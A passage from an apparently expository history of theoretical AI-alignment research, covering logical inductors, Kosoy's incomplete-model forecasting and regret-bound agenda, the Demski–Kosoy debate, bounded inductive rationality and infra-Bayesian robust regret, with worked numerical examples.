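Kosoy answered that a shortened list would still give the same guarantee against the traders that remain. For instance, a single trader is enough to show that the prices of one sequence of theorems come within ε of $1. Rob replied that the theorems provide infinitely many such properties, that the shortened list would keep only finitely many of them, and that one would have to work out which ones.

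Kosoy also proposed ordering the traders by simplicity, because simple patterns are more likely to matter. A trader with an L-bit program could have a weight of 2^(−L), as hypotheses do in Solomonoff induction. This requires a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The trader with the 100-bit program would have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With a budget of $1, its wealth could grow to at most 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, and if it reinvested, the market could make the same error at most 746 times. The trader also would not have to wait until day 10³⁰, because in Kosoy's version gamblers with a limit on the size of their bets can all take part from the first day, although no real computer could simulate them all.

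Rob and Kosoy disagreed about whether this kind of ordering is as well founded as those in ordinary learning theory. Their example was structural risk minimization, a method for choosing among classes of hypotheses of increasing richness. A statistician can use it to fit a curve to data without deciding in advance whether to use a straight line, a quadratic or a polynomial of higher degree. A richer class fits the data more closely but is more likely to fit the noise, and the method balances closeness of fit against that risk. Rob thought that it works because the mathematics provides a good order, from poorer classes to richer ones, and that with any other order it would still find the best class eventually, but far too late.

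Kosoy answered that the mathematics allows many sequences of classes. We start with low-degree polynomials because we expect most functions in the real world to be fairly smooth, and that expectation is a prior, like a preference for short trading programs. The method's error bound also depends on which class contains the comparison hypothesis, so it too may converge slowly if that class comes late in the sequence.

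By the end, their positions were closer. Kosoy agreed that the absence of unlimited profits is too weak a property by itself, but considered it a necessary and non-trivial step towards stronger ones, and expected the construction to have stronger properties. Rob accepted that a version of LIA with a good ordering might perform well, but thought the reasons would have little to do with the criterion. He wrote that if a framework leads only to weak results and puts the obvious improvements out of reach, the framework may be at fault.

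The finite bound shows that LIA has a property much stronger than the one in the definition, as Kosoy expected, but the definition does not imply the bound, as Rob argued. For example, a logical inductor's first trillion price lists can be all zeros, and a trader that buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day then gains a trillion dollars from it. Any number could replace the trillion, so no bound given by a formula in k and b can hold for every logical inductor.

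The bound also does not cover the computation needed to find each day's prices. Eisenstat doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, because it is very hard to find a fixed point of a function known only to be continuous.

### Forecasting when the hypotheses are incomplete

Kosoy's own use for these methods was a forecasting problem that Bayesian learning handles badly. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, numbered from 0, each odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it, as in 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The even-numbered bits may follow a rule too complicated for the forecaster to learn, but a good forecaster should still notice the copying.

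A Bayesian learner can reject a correct pattern when the only hypothesis that contains it is wrong about something else. For example, a learner might start with two equally likely hypotheses. The first is that the odd terms are copies and each even term is 1 with a probability of 99%. The second is that every bit is an independent fair coin flip. If all the bits are in fact 0, the copying hypothesis gives each pair a probability of 0.01 and the coin hypothesis gives it 0.25, so every pair multiplies the odds in favour of coin flips by 25. After three pairs the odds are 15,625 to 1, and the learner gives the next copy a probability of barely more than 50%, although the copying has never failed.

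*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) solves this problem by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, which means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its members. The model of copying is the set of all distributions in which every odd term is certain to equal the term before it. It contains a distribution for every possible behaviour of the even terms, so no even term can be evidence against it.

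Other incomplete models restrict probabilities without making anything certain. For example, suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2 at each step, but 30% of the time it ignores what it measures and reports one of the three uniformly at random. Each value then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. The incomplete model is the set of all distributions that satisfy this condition at every step.

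Kosoy's setting is a compromise between full realizability and no realizability assumption. The environment must satisfy one of the forecaster's incomplete models, but it can otherwise behave in any way, and its next outcome may even depend on the forecast. Methods without a realizability assumption, such as prediction with expert advice, usually guarantee only short-term forecasts.

### How gamblers enforce a model

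As in LIA, the forecaster sets prices in a market, but the bets are on future observations rather than sentences. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, whose bets are profitable on average if the model is true. In the copying example, suppose the forecaster sees an even term and assigns an 80% probability to the next term being the same. A gambler can buy a share in that event for 80 cents and will receive $1.

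Suppose the forecast for the noisy sensor assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50 to the values 0, 1 and 2. A share that pays $1 if the next value is 0 costs 5 cents. Under every distribution in the model, the share is worth at least 10 cents on average, so the gambler expects to gain at least 5 cents without knowing which distribution is true.

The Hahn-Banach separation theorem implies that such a bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside the model. In two dimensions, the theorem means that a straight line can separate a closed convex shape from any point outside it. In the space of probability distributions, such a dividing line corresponds to a bet. The bet's price is its expected value under the forecast, which is lower than its expected value under every member of the model. The models have to be convex because, if the set had a dent, a forecast inside the dent could be wrong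 even though no bet would be favourable under every member.

The forecaster combines the gamblers of all its models and chooses a forecast at which the combination cannot make a profit, whatever happens next. LIA uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers finite lists of prices. Kosoy's forecasts are distributions over infinite sequences, so he needs the Kakutani-Glicksberg-Fan theorem, which covers infinitely many dimensions. Since the combined gambler cannot profit and no member can lose more than its budget, each member's total winnings are limited.

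Random observations add a further difficulty. In logical induction, a trader that buys theorems below $1 is certain to profit in the end. But the gambler who buys shares in the value 0 for 5 cents loses in most rounds and profits only on average over many rounds. Kosoy therefore defines a class of prudent gambling strategies and uses the theory of martingales, which describe a gambler's fortune in a fair game, to show that the forecast converges to the model with probability 1.

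### What the forecasting theorem guarantees

Kosoy's main theorem starts from any countable list of incomplete models. There is a forecaster such that, for every model M on the list and every distribution in M, if that distribution generates the observations, then with probability 1

dₙ(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

Here Fₙ is the forecast after n observations, and Mₙ is roughly the set of forecasts that the members of M would make after the same observations. dₙ is the distance from Fₙ to the nearest forecast in Mₙ.

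With copying on the list, the forecaster will therefore become almost certain that the next odd term will equal the term before it. It will also become almost certain, before seeing an even term, that the next two terms will match, though it may have no idea whether they will be zeros or ones. The same holds for the pair ten or a hundred places ahead. If the environment satisfies several incomplete models at once, the forecast converges to each of them. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are complete descriptions can't combine partial knowledge in this way unless one of them already contains the combination.

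The distance measure determines how far ahead the forecasts must be reliable. In Kosoy's example, two sequences that first differ m steps into the future are 2^(−m) apart, so an error ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. The forecast becomes accurate over any fixed horizon, but the time this takes may depend on the horizon. Merging of opinions gives a stronger result for Bayesian learners when one of their hypotheses is true. Once such a learner has nearly converged, its forecasts are reliable arbitrarily far ahead.

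Online learning already had a method for the copying example, but only for predicting the next observation. The method treats the pattern as a "sleeping expert", which makes forecasts in some rounds and abstains in others. Kosoy's theorem also covers experts that predict only one property of an observation, such as whether a number between 0 and 3 is odd.

Like the guarantees that Rob criticised, the theorem describes only the limit and gives no convergence rate or bound on the forecaster's total error. The proof uses a separate gambler for each margin of error, so greater accuracy depends on gamblers that may have less weight. Kosoy also leaves computation out of the analysis, and the fixed-point theorem shows that suitable forecasts exist but not how to calculate them.

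When Rob raised the missing convergence rate, Kosoy guessed what a finite-time result might look like. Suppose the observations are bits and a correct incomplete model limits the probability of a 1 to between 0.4 and 0.6. A forecast of 0.3 is then off by 0.1. Kosoy expected the sum of these deviations over all rounds to have a bound like those in online learning, with a term that depends on the model's weight. This was only a conjecture in 2017, and the first market algorithm in this line of work with explicit error bounds dates from 2025.

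## 2018 to 2021: The argument that a theory of agents needs regret bounds

In 2017 Kosoy defended logical induction against the charge that its guarantees were too weak. In 2018 Kosoy published the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme based on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act. Between 2019 and 2021, Kosoy and the MIRI researcher Abram Demski argued online about whether a theory of agents needs logic. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* restated the programme in 2023.

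Kosoy made the case against logical induction piecemeal. Put together, it has four premises:

1. A theory of rational agency should state what a rational agent achieves, as a property that one can prove an algorithm has.
2. The algorithm should have this property in every environment of some broad class, and not only on average.
3. The property should concern reward, because predictions are useful to an agent only if they help it to act.
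4. The logical induction criterion limits only what traders can gain by betting on sentences.

Logical induction is therefore not a theory of rational agency, which would need something like a regret bound. The benchmark for regret here is the reward the agent could have expected if it had known the environment from the start. In a later comment, Kosoy wrote that logical induction "doesn't have interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning."

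Kosoy prefers to start from properties because we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is. Kosoy requires an agent to succeed in every environment of a class, partly because of an argument from evolution. Human intelligence evolved in a narrow range of prehistoric environments but later enabled people to reach the Moon. Kosoy finds this easier to explain if intelligence works in most environments than if it only does well on average.

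However, no agent can have low regret in every computable environment. Kosoy's example is a panel with two buttons. One leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the only way to find out which is which is to press one. Whichever button the agent chooses, there is an environment in which it leads to hell. Proving a regret bound therefore requires assuming that the environment has no such traps or that the agent has some prior knowledge of them, for example from a human adviser.

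One commenter concluded that regret bounds are the wrong goal for an agent that makes decisions for a civilization, because such decisions are full of traps. The commenter preferred an agent that does well on average under a good prior. Kosoy answered that such an agent can be paranoid. If it finds it plausible enough that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and so never learn otherwise. But Kosoy admitted that the concept of a trap needed more work. For example, if a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment, both buttons have the same expected reward, and neither choice causes any regret.

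### How this differs from the defence of 2017

Kosoy still accepted the use of limits. According to a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, apparently by Kosoy, a reasonable algorithm's average regret under some natural prior only has to vanish in the limit. The agenda also defines learning by a limit, but a different one from those in logical induction. It multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, and lets γ approach 1.

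For example, suppose an agent receives no reward for its first 100 steps and the maximum reward at every step after that. If γ is 0.999, it loses about 9.5% of the total value. If γ is 0.99999, it loses about 0.1%. As the agent becomes more patient, a fixed period of learning loses a smaller share of the total value, while a mistake that ruins the rest of its life still loses just as much. A guarantee about the agent's eventual behavior would ignore all the reward it lost before then.

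The two positions are consistent, because in 2017 Kosoy defended the criterion only as a step towards stronger properties. The later objection is that the criterion's theorems concern the wrong quantity, so a convergence rate for a logical inductor's prices would address Rob's complaint but not this objection.

Forecasting was Kosoy's main application in 2017, but by 2019 Kosoy was unsure how much the forecasting method mattered, because an agent can choose the action with the best worst case without first settling on a forecast. Kosoy acknowledged that logical induction had encouraged the move from complete hypotheses to incomplete models, but said, "I just don't think logic is the important part there."

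### Why accurate predictions can leave regret high

The premise about reward matters because an agent with good predictions can still make bad decisions. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between $5 and $10. The agent may not learn to take the $10.

Suppose the agent compares the inductor's estimates of what it will receive if it takes the five and if it takes the ten. The estimates are $5 for the five and almost nothing for the ten, so the agent takes the five. Every day, the inductor correctly predicts that the agent will take the five and receive $5. But the agent receives $5 a day less than it would by taking the ten, so after 1,000 days its regret is $5,000.

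Traders can't correct the false belief. The conditional probability of being paid $10, given that the agent takes the ten, is the price of "the agent takes the ten and is paid $10" divided by the price of "the agent takes the ten." If these prices are $0.00001 and $0.001, the conditional probability is 1%. A trader who knows better can buy one share of the first sentence and sell a hundredth of a share of the second, at a net cost of zero. If the agent took the ten, the trader would gain 99 cents. But the agent takes the five, so both sentences are false and the trader gains nothing. Traders with false beliefs about the ten lose nothing either, because such a bet is in effect void when its condition fails, as a commenter on Garrabrant's post explains.

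A regret bound excludes this agent if the class contains two environments that differ only in what the ten pays, such as $10 in the first and nothing in the second. An agent that never takes the ten in the second environment receives the same observations in both, so it never takes the ten in the first either, and its regret there grows by $5 a day. An agent with low regret in both has to try the ten at least once, which costs $5 if the ten pays nothing.

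An agent that picked at random on 1% of days would also discover its mistake, because the conditional bets would sometimes pay out. But that is an extra rule for the agent, and the logical induction criterion doesn't require it.

### Demski's case for logic

Kosoy had claimed that one can judge hypotheses by how well they predict observations, without using logic. Demski replied in 2019 that a similar argument would make prediction unnecessary, since an agent could judge strategies by the rewards they earn. Yet prediction seems important to intelligence, because it lets an agent learn by watching before it has to act. Demski suggested that mathematical reasoning goes further and lets an agent learn about a situation before observing it.

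In chess, for example, an agent that has just learned the rules can practice by playing thousands of games in its head before its first real one. Demski could not turn this into a formal requirement, since no learning theory can promise success on the first try. But he thought a theory should account for agents that usually do succeed.

Jack Gallagher had suggested a condition to Demski that makes the idea more precise. We can evaluate an agent's choice by treating the problem as one of a sequence of similar problems and asking whether the agent eventually does well, but we should not give the agent the sequence. It has to work out which imagined cases resemble the one it faces, because a designer who supplied the sequence would already have done that part of the reasoning.

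Demski also argued that people estimate the probability of mathematical sentences, and that a theory of reasoning should explain how. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a conjecture long before anyone proves it. Demski thought logical induction showed what it means to estimate these probabilities well. He conceded that people can't be using it themselves, because it takes far too much computation, so part of the phenomenon remains unexplained.

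Kosoy was not convinced that logic has much to do with earning reward. Regret bounds are not stated in terms of prediction, but the algorithms Kosoy used to prove them rely on it. Posterior sampling, for instance, picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs and then follows the best policy for that hypothesis. The theorem connects these predictions to reward. Kosoy knew of no comparable result for logic but said one would be very interesting. Kosoy also argued that an agent playing chess still needs experience to find out the rules. Demski agreed, but pointed out that the agent might get enough experience to learn the rules and still not enough to learn to play well.

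The chess argument is compatible with regret bounds. It implies that a good bound should count real trials and computations separately, because an agent with time to think should need fewer real trials. The argument about conjectures is harder to reconcile with such bounds, because it implies that a theory should explain something people do whether or not it earns them any reward.

### Turing reinforcement learning

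Kosoy responded to the chess argument by proposing Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can run any program on a computer for a limited time and treats the output as another observation. The agent's prior includes the knowledge that the same computation always gives the same answer, and its hypotheses can refer to programs. One hypothesis might be that some part of the world behaves like the output of a particular program. The agent decides which programs are worth running and when, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides in advance which programs are among the hypotheses.

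For example, suppose a machine displays a number in each round, and the agent has one second to guess whether a lamp will light up. The lamp lights up if the number is prime. Two hypotheses are both correct:

- H₁: the lamp lights up if trial division finds no factor. This program is short but too slow for large numbers.
- H₂: the lamp lights up if a fast primality test reports a prime. This program is much longer.

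Suppose H₁ takes 50 bits to write down and H₂ takes 500, and each round eliminates about half of the remaining false hypotheses. The agent then needs about 50 rounds to identify H₁ and 500 to identify H₂. But it can also consider the mathematical hypothesis M that the two programs always agree, and test M between rounds by running both programs on numbers it chooses. After 50 rounds and enough spare computation, it can combine H₁ with M and use the fast test, 450 rounds earlier than if it had learned only from the lamp.

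Under Kosoy's proposed guarantee, an agent should learn to exploit any combination of a mathematical hypothesis M and a physical hypothesis H if it has enough computational observations for the complexity of M and enough physical observations for the complexity of H. This gives the agent the practice that Demski wanted it to have before its first real attempt. It doesn't have to prove that the two programs agree, just as a physicist doesn't have to prove a law of nature.

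In 2019 this was a goal rather than a theorem, and Kosoy called the idea "rather half-baked." Regret bounds also do not guarantee that an algorithm is practical. In the agenda, a weakly feasible algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, which can still be exponential in their length. A strongly feasible algorithm takes polynomial time even for the full set of hypotheses. In 2021 Kosoy knew of strongly feasible algorithms only for very limited classes, such as environments with few states. Kosoy considered them impossible for the class of all short programs with a fixed polynomial time limit, but hoped for a useful class in between and took the success of deep learning as a sign that one exists.

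### Whether a guarantee explains correct reasoning

In 2021 Demski raised a different objection, that an algorithm might meet a learning guarantee without showing what correct reasoning looks like. His example was a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. An agent that reasons by formal proof can conclude that it should never cross. A reinforcement learner might cross safely because it eventually discards every hypothesis that gives bad advice. We would then know that it solves the problem but not where the argument against crossing goes wrong.

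Kosoy asked for an example in which an agent with a learning guarantee would do badly because it failed to respect logic. Demski had no example and did not claim that such an agent would be defective. He argued that a highly capable agent probably uses logical reasoning internally, and that a theory that leaves this out is less informative.

Kosoy in turn questioned why it matters whether traders could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody in its environment can offer it those trades. Beliefs serve decisions, so Kosoy thought that requirements on beliefs should follow from requirements on decisions. Demski agreed that this was a weakness of arguments about exploitation, but defended them on the ground that they lead to many properties that seem right for other reasons.

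They also disagreed about which goals a theory has to cover. Suppose an agent wants only that someone presses a certain button at some point. It can always put this off until tomorrow, and no observation will ever show that the button will stay unpressed forever. Demski sketched an argument that an agent using a logical inductor would eventually press it. Pressing the button today is certain to meet the goal, while waiting always leaves some chance that the agent will never press it. If the button in fact stays unpressed, the inductor's probability that it will never be pressed does not shrink to zero, so pressing it eventually looks better than waiting.

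Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem and was sceptical of goals that depend on an infinite future. Demski thought human values might depend on one, if they are what people would arrive at after unlimited reflection. He suspected that a broader theory, perhaps in the form of a market with different prices for buyers and sellers, would include both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy and Appel were developing by then. He did not claim that logical induction could replace infra-Bayesianism.

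### Prices that never change

Demski also had to defend the logical induction criterion against doubts about its definition. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a 2018 post by a researcher writing as Diffractor, proves that a market whose prices never change cannot meet the criterion. A trader can exploit such a market even if its prices are the ones a logical inductor converges to.

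The proof uses sentences about an infinite string of bits whose values the axioms leave open. Exactly one of the 2ᵐ possibilities for the first m bits is correct. Their prices must add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. Each day the trader sells the shares it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence in a list of all these possibilities. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. When it reaches the cheapest sentence about the first 20 bits, its dollar buys at least 1,048,576 shares, each worth $1 if the sentence is true. Its possible winnings have no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

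Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong because it restricts how prices approach their limit as well as the limit itself. One suggested remedy was to ignore profits that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. Another was to count a trader as exploiting the market only if its wealth tends to infinity, which excludes traders whose wealth keeps rising and falling back. A comment on the post sketches a trader that beats constant prices even under the second remedy.

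In 2021 Demski reported that a relaxed version of the criterion does allow constant prices. This creates the opposite problem, since a fixed list of probabilities would count as rational even though it involves no learning. Demski proposed requiring an algorithm to meet the relaxed criterion for every deductive process. A fixed list can meet it for one deductive process only because someone has built in the right answers, and it will fail when the theorems are different. According to Demski, an algorithm that meets the relaxed criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. He credited most of the proof to Eisenstat, but cited it from memory and had not written it up.

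If the result is correct, the choice of version matters little, and LIA satisfies both because it works for any deductive process. But neither version gives a rate, because both still allow arbitrary prices for any finite number of days.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, carry the idea of competing traders over from beliefs to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It competes with a list of hypotheses, such as all programs within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

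- It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards has a limit of at most zero.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The rewards in those tests must then fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

These conditions solve the problem of the five and the ten. Suppose the five gives a reward of 0.5 and the ten gives a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1. An agent that takes the five and estimates 0.5 has to test this hypothesis by taking the ten, and it receives 1 each time. The agent therefore cannot reject the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since it may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, so it has to take the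 ten almost always.

More generally, if an efficient program can identify in each round an option guaranteed to yield at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. A similar theorem covers pseudorandom rewards. For example, if remote binary digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, an agent choosing between such a digit and a fixed payment learns to take the digit when the payment is below 1/2.

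To construct such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's advice and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up to infinity, so that none is excluded forever.

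Unlike LIA, this algorithm does not have to search for a fixed point. If the hypotheses take at most a constant times g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs more steps than they do, but only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Without that factor, the agent would be only as fast as the hypotheses, and one of them could simulate it, recommend an option that it was not going to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis.

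The theorems concern only the limit, but the proof contains finite bounds, as the proof for LIA does. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. The total is then only about 24 after a million rounds, but the tenth hypothesis may need about 10⁴³ rounds to accumulate a wealth of 1, which is enough for any bid. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the paper's conditions, and reduces the wait to about 2,600 rounds. If hypothesis i always keeps its promises and needs Nᵢ rounds to accumulate a wealth of 1, the same proof then gives

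agent's total reward ≥ total promised by hypothesis i − Nᵢ − 3.3·√T

For the tenth hypothesis and a million rounds, the shortfall is at most about 5,900, or 0.006 per round. This limits how far the agent can fall behind a reliable promise, but it is not a regret bound, because there may be no reliable promise for the best policy.

Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard of rationality. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that doesn't randomize always gets 1/2 less than the other option would have paid. Agents that can randomize independently of the environment can achieve low regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues consider it implausible that rationality should require randomizing.

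Their other example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward and its regret are

reward = 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)·p/4

regret = p²/4

If the agent always chooses option 1, its reward is 3/4 and its regret is 1/4. If it always chooses option 2, its regret is zero but its reward is only 1/4, so minimizing regret leads to the lowest possible reward.

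This counts against a benchmark based on the reward the other option would have given in the same round, but not against the benchmark in Kosoy's agenda, which is the reward the agent could expect if it knew the environment. An agent that knew these rules would always choose option 1 and receive 3/4, so always choosing option 1 has no regret by that measure. Kosoy had made a similar point about the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where a reinforcement learner that faces the problem repeatedly learns to make the choice followed by more money.

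The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues thus meets Kosoy's demand for a guarantee about reward, but only for the current round. Their agent ignores how its choice affects later decisions, so the guarantees do not cover an agent that has to give up reward now to earn more later. The guarantees also do not include the coherence properties of logical induction, and the paper leaves open whether one could modify its conditions to imply them.

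## 2020 to 2024: Infra-Bayesianism and its first guarantees

Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning assume realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents that cannot meet this assumption. Its simplest hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, like the incomplete models in Kosoy's 2017 forecasting method. However, its guarantees concern reward rather than forecasts.

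An exact model of a world that contains the agent would take more computation than the agent can perform. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave a second reason why an agent can't have such a model. If a hypothesis predicted the agent's next action, the agent could look up the prediction and do the opposite.

An ordinary Bayesian agent is nevertheless certain that one of its hypotheses is true, and therefore that the world is simple enough for it to compute. If that is wrong, its regret bound does not apply. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which an agent sees a 0 or a 1 in each round and chooses between action a, which has no loss, and action b, which has a loss of 0.1. Under each of its hypotheses, the observations are independent flips of a coin with some fixed bias. The agent takes b as long as the observations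 alternate perfectly (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on), and takes a forever after the first exception. Whatever the bias, the alternation ends so soon that the agent takes b at most 2.2 times on average, so its expected regret is at most 0.22. But if the observations alternate forever, the agent takes b and loses 0.1 in every round.

### Imprecise beliefs and robust regret

An imprecise belief is a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent judges an action by its worst-case expectation, the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this with an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. If the agent believes only that between 40% and 60% of the balls are red, each bet has a worst-case expectation of $40. For an urn with exactly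 50 balls of each colour, each bet is worth $50. In experiments, people also tend to value the bets on the unknown urn less. No single probability of red can explain this, because the values of the two bets would then add up to $100.

Randomizing can raise a worst-case expectation. If the agent flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, it expects $50 whatever the urn contains. An agent with a single probability distribution never gains by randomizing.

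Infra-Bayesian agents also have a prior, but each hypothesis in it is an imprecise belief. The value of a policy is the average, over the prior, of its worst-case expectation under each hypothesis:

value = Σ (prior probability of H) × (lowest expected reward under any distribution in H)

For example, suppose an agent will pull one of two arms once, for a reward between 0 and 1, and has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, arm A's expected reward is at least 0.7 and arm B's could be anything. Under the second, B's is at least 0.9 and A's could be anything. The worst-case expected reward, averaged over the two hypotheses, is 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, so the agent pulls B. The agent assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves unspecified, so more informative hypotheses make it less pessimistic.

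Kosoy and Appel also use objects more general than convex sets, so that an agent can update on an observation without abandoning an earlier plan. The bounds that follow require only convex sets.

Robust regret adapts regret to such hypotheses. In a bandit problem, the agent pulls one arm x in each round, and a hypothesis H assigns to each arm a set H(x) of possible distributions. The best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew H is

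V(H) = max over arms x of [ min over p in H(x) of E_p(reward) ]

The robust regret after T rounds is then

T·V(H) − min E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where rₜ is the reward in round t. The minimum covers every environment that H allows, including those that choose a new distribution from H(x) in each round in response to everything the agent has done. A bound on robust regret is therefore a lower limit on the agent's expected reward in any of these environments.

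### What low robust regret promises

A bandit has two arms, A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1. Under the hypothesis H_A, arm A gives an average reward of at least 0.7 in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Arm B could give no reward, so V(H_A) is 0.7. An agent that knew H_A was true would pull A. A second hypothesis, H_B, gives the agent something to learn. Under H_B, arm B gives an average reward of at least 0.7, and arm A could give any reward.

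A simple rule has low robust regret under both hypotheses over 10,000 rounds. The agent pulls A until its total reward is 200 less than 0.7 times the number of rounds played, then switches to B permanently.

- If H_A is true, a shortfall of 200 would be very bad luck. By a version of Hoeffding's inequality, its probability is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. Even if the agent then lost 0.7 in all 10,000 rounds, this would add less than 3 to its expected regret.
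- If H_B is true, the agent may lose up to 200.7 before it switches, but B then pays at least 0.7 on average.

The robust regret is below 201 in both cases, so the agent's expected total is at least 6,799. This holds even if the other arm misleads the agent by giving high rewards at first, because the agent keeps those rewards.

The same bound permits behaviour that looks foolish. If A yields 0.7 and B yields 0.9 in every round, the agent never leaves A and collects 2,000 less reward than it could have, yet it has no robust regret under H_A. If A yields 1 in every round and B yields 0, an agent could waste 30% of its pulls on B and still average 0.7. If both hypotheses are false, the bound guarantees nothing.

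Adding hypotheses to the class would reduce this slack. Suppose the class also includes the hypothesis that B pays at least 0.9. A bound for the whole class applies to every true hypothesis, so when B pays 0.9, the agent has to earn nearly 9,000. But a larger class usually takes longer to learn.

### Finite classes and adversarial bandits

In 2021 Kosoy reported having concrete regret bounds only for toy settings. One general result follows from an older theory. Suppose an agent acts for T episodes of fixed length and has N hypotheses about what can happen in an episode. For each hypothesis i, some policy has the best worst-case reward, Vᵢ, and the agent can treat these N policies as the arms of a bandit.

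In an adversarial bandit problem, an opponent may change the arms' rewards in every round, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Known algorithms guarantee a total reward within order √(N·T) of the best single arm's. If hypothesis i is true, its policy would earn at least Vᵢ on average in each episode, whatever happened in earlier ones. So for some constant c,

agent's expected total reward ≥ T·Vᵢ − c·√(N·T)

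For this reason, Kosoy leaves bandits with finitely many arms to such algorithms. The bound is frequentist, holds for every T and requires only that the environment satisfy one of the imprecise hypotheses. However, because the agent finds out how only one policy performs in each episode, the bound grows with the square root of N, whereas the bound for expert advice grows only with the logarithm of N. If c is 1 and there are a million hypotheses, the average regret falls to 0.01 only after ten billion episodes. The agent also has to compute the best policy for each hypothesis, which may be infeasible.

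If the agent's life doesn't divide into episodes, one mistake can have lasting effects. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a theorem by Kosoy for this case. The theorem covers hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does within the limits of the hypothesis. This condition excludes traps such as the button that leads to hell. The agent's robust regret, as a share of the total value at stake, then tends to zero as the agent becomes more patient, but the theorem gives no convergence rate.

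### Playing a game against an unseen opponent

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang et al., 2020) proves a bound that depends on the number of states and actions instead of the number of hypotheses. In each step of a Markov game, the actions of a player and an opponent together determine the reward and the next state. The player sees the states and its own rewards but never the opponent's actions, so it can't learn the rules of the game, even from infinitely many episodes.

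In such a game, no learner can always compete with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues prove this with a game that works like a combination lock. The player makes L binary choices in each episode and receives the high reward only if all are right. The opponent shuffles the states at random, so nothing the player sees before the end helps it guess the combination. The problem is then as hard as a bandit with 2ᴸ arms. With 30 choices, the regret can grow linearly for about the first billion episodes.

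They therefore use the game's minimax value as the benchmark, which is the best average reward that the player can guarantee against any opponent. Kosoy points out that one can read the result as a bound for decision processes with imprecise hypotheses. Each action in each state then has a set of possible distributions over the next state, and an imaginary opponent chooses from that set. The regret in T episodes of L steps, with S states and A actions per step, is at most of order

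L²·(S·A)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

for large enough T, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of actions available to the opponent does not appear. This is important for imprecise hypotheses, because a convex set with many corners corresponds to an opponent with many actions.

The algorithm also needs little memory and computation. Its memory use is proportional to L·S·A, and unlike some earlier methods, it does not have to solve a game at every step. But learning may still be slow. With 10 steps per episode, 100 states, 10 actions and rewards of at most 1 per step, the bound guarantees an average regret of 1 per episode only after a billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. That regret is a tenth of the maximum reward per episode. Guaranteeing an average ten times lower takes 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times for a bound that grows like √T.

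### Infinitely many arms

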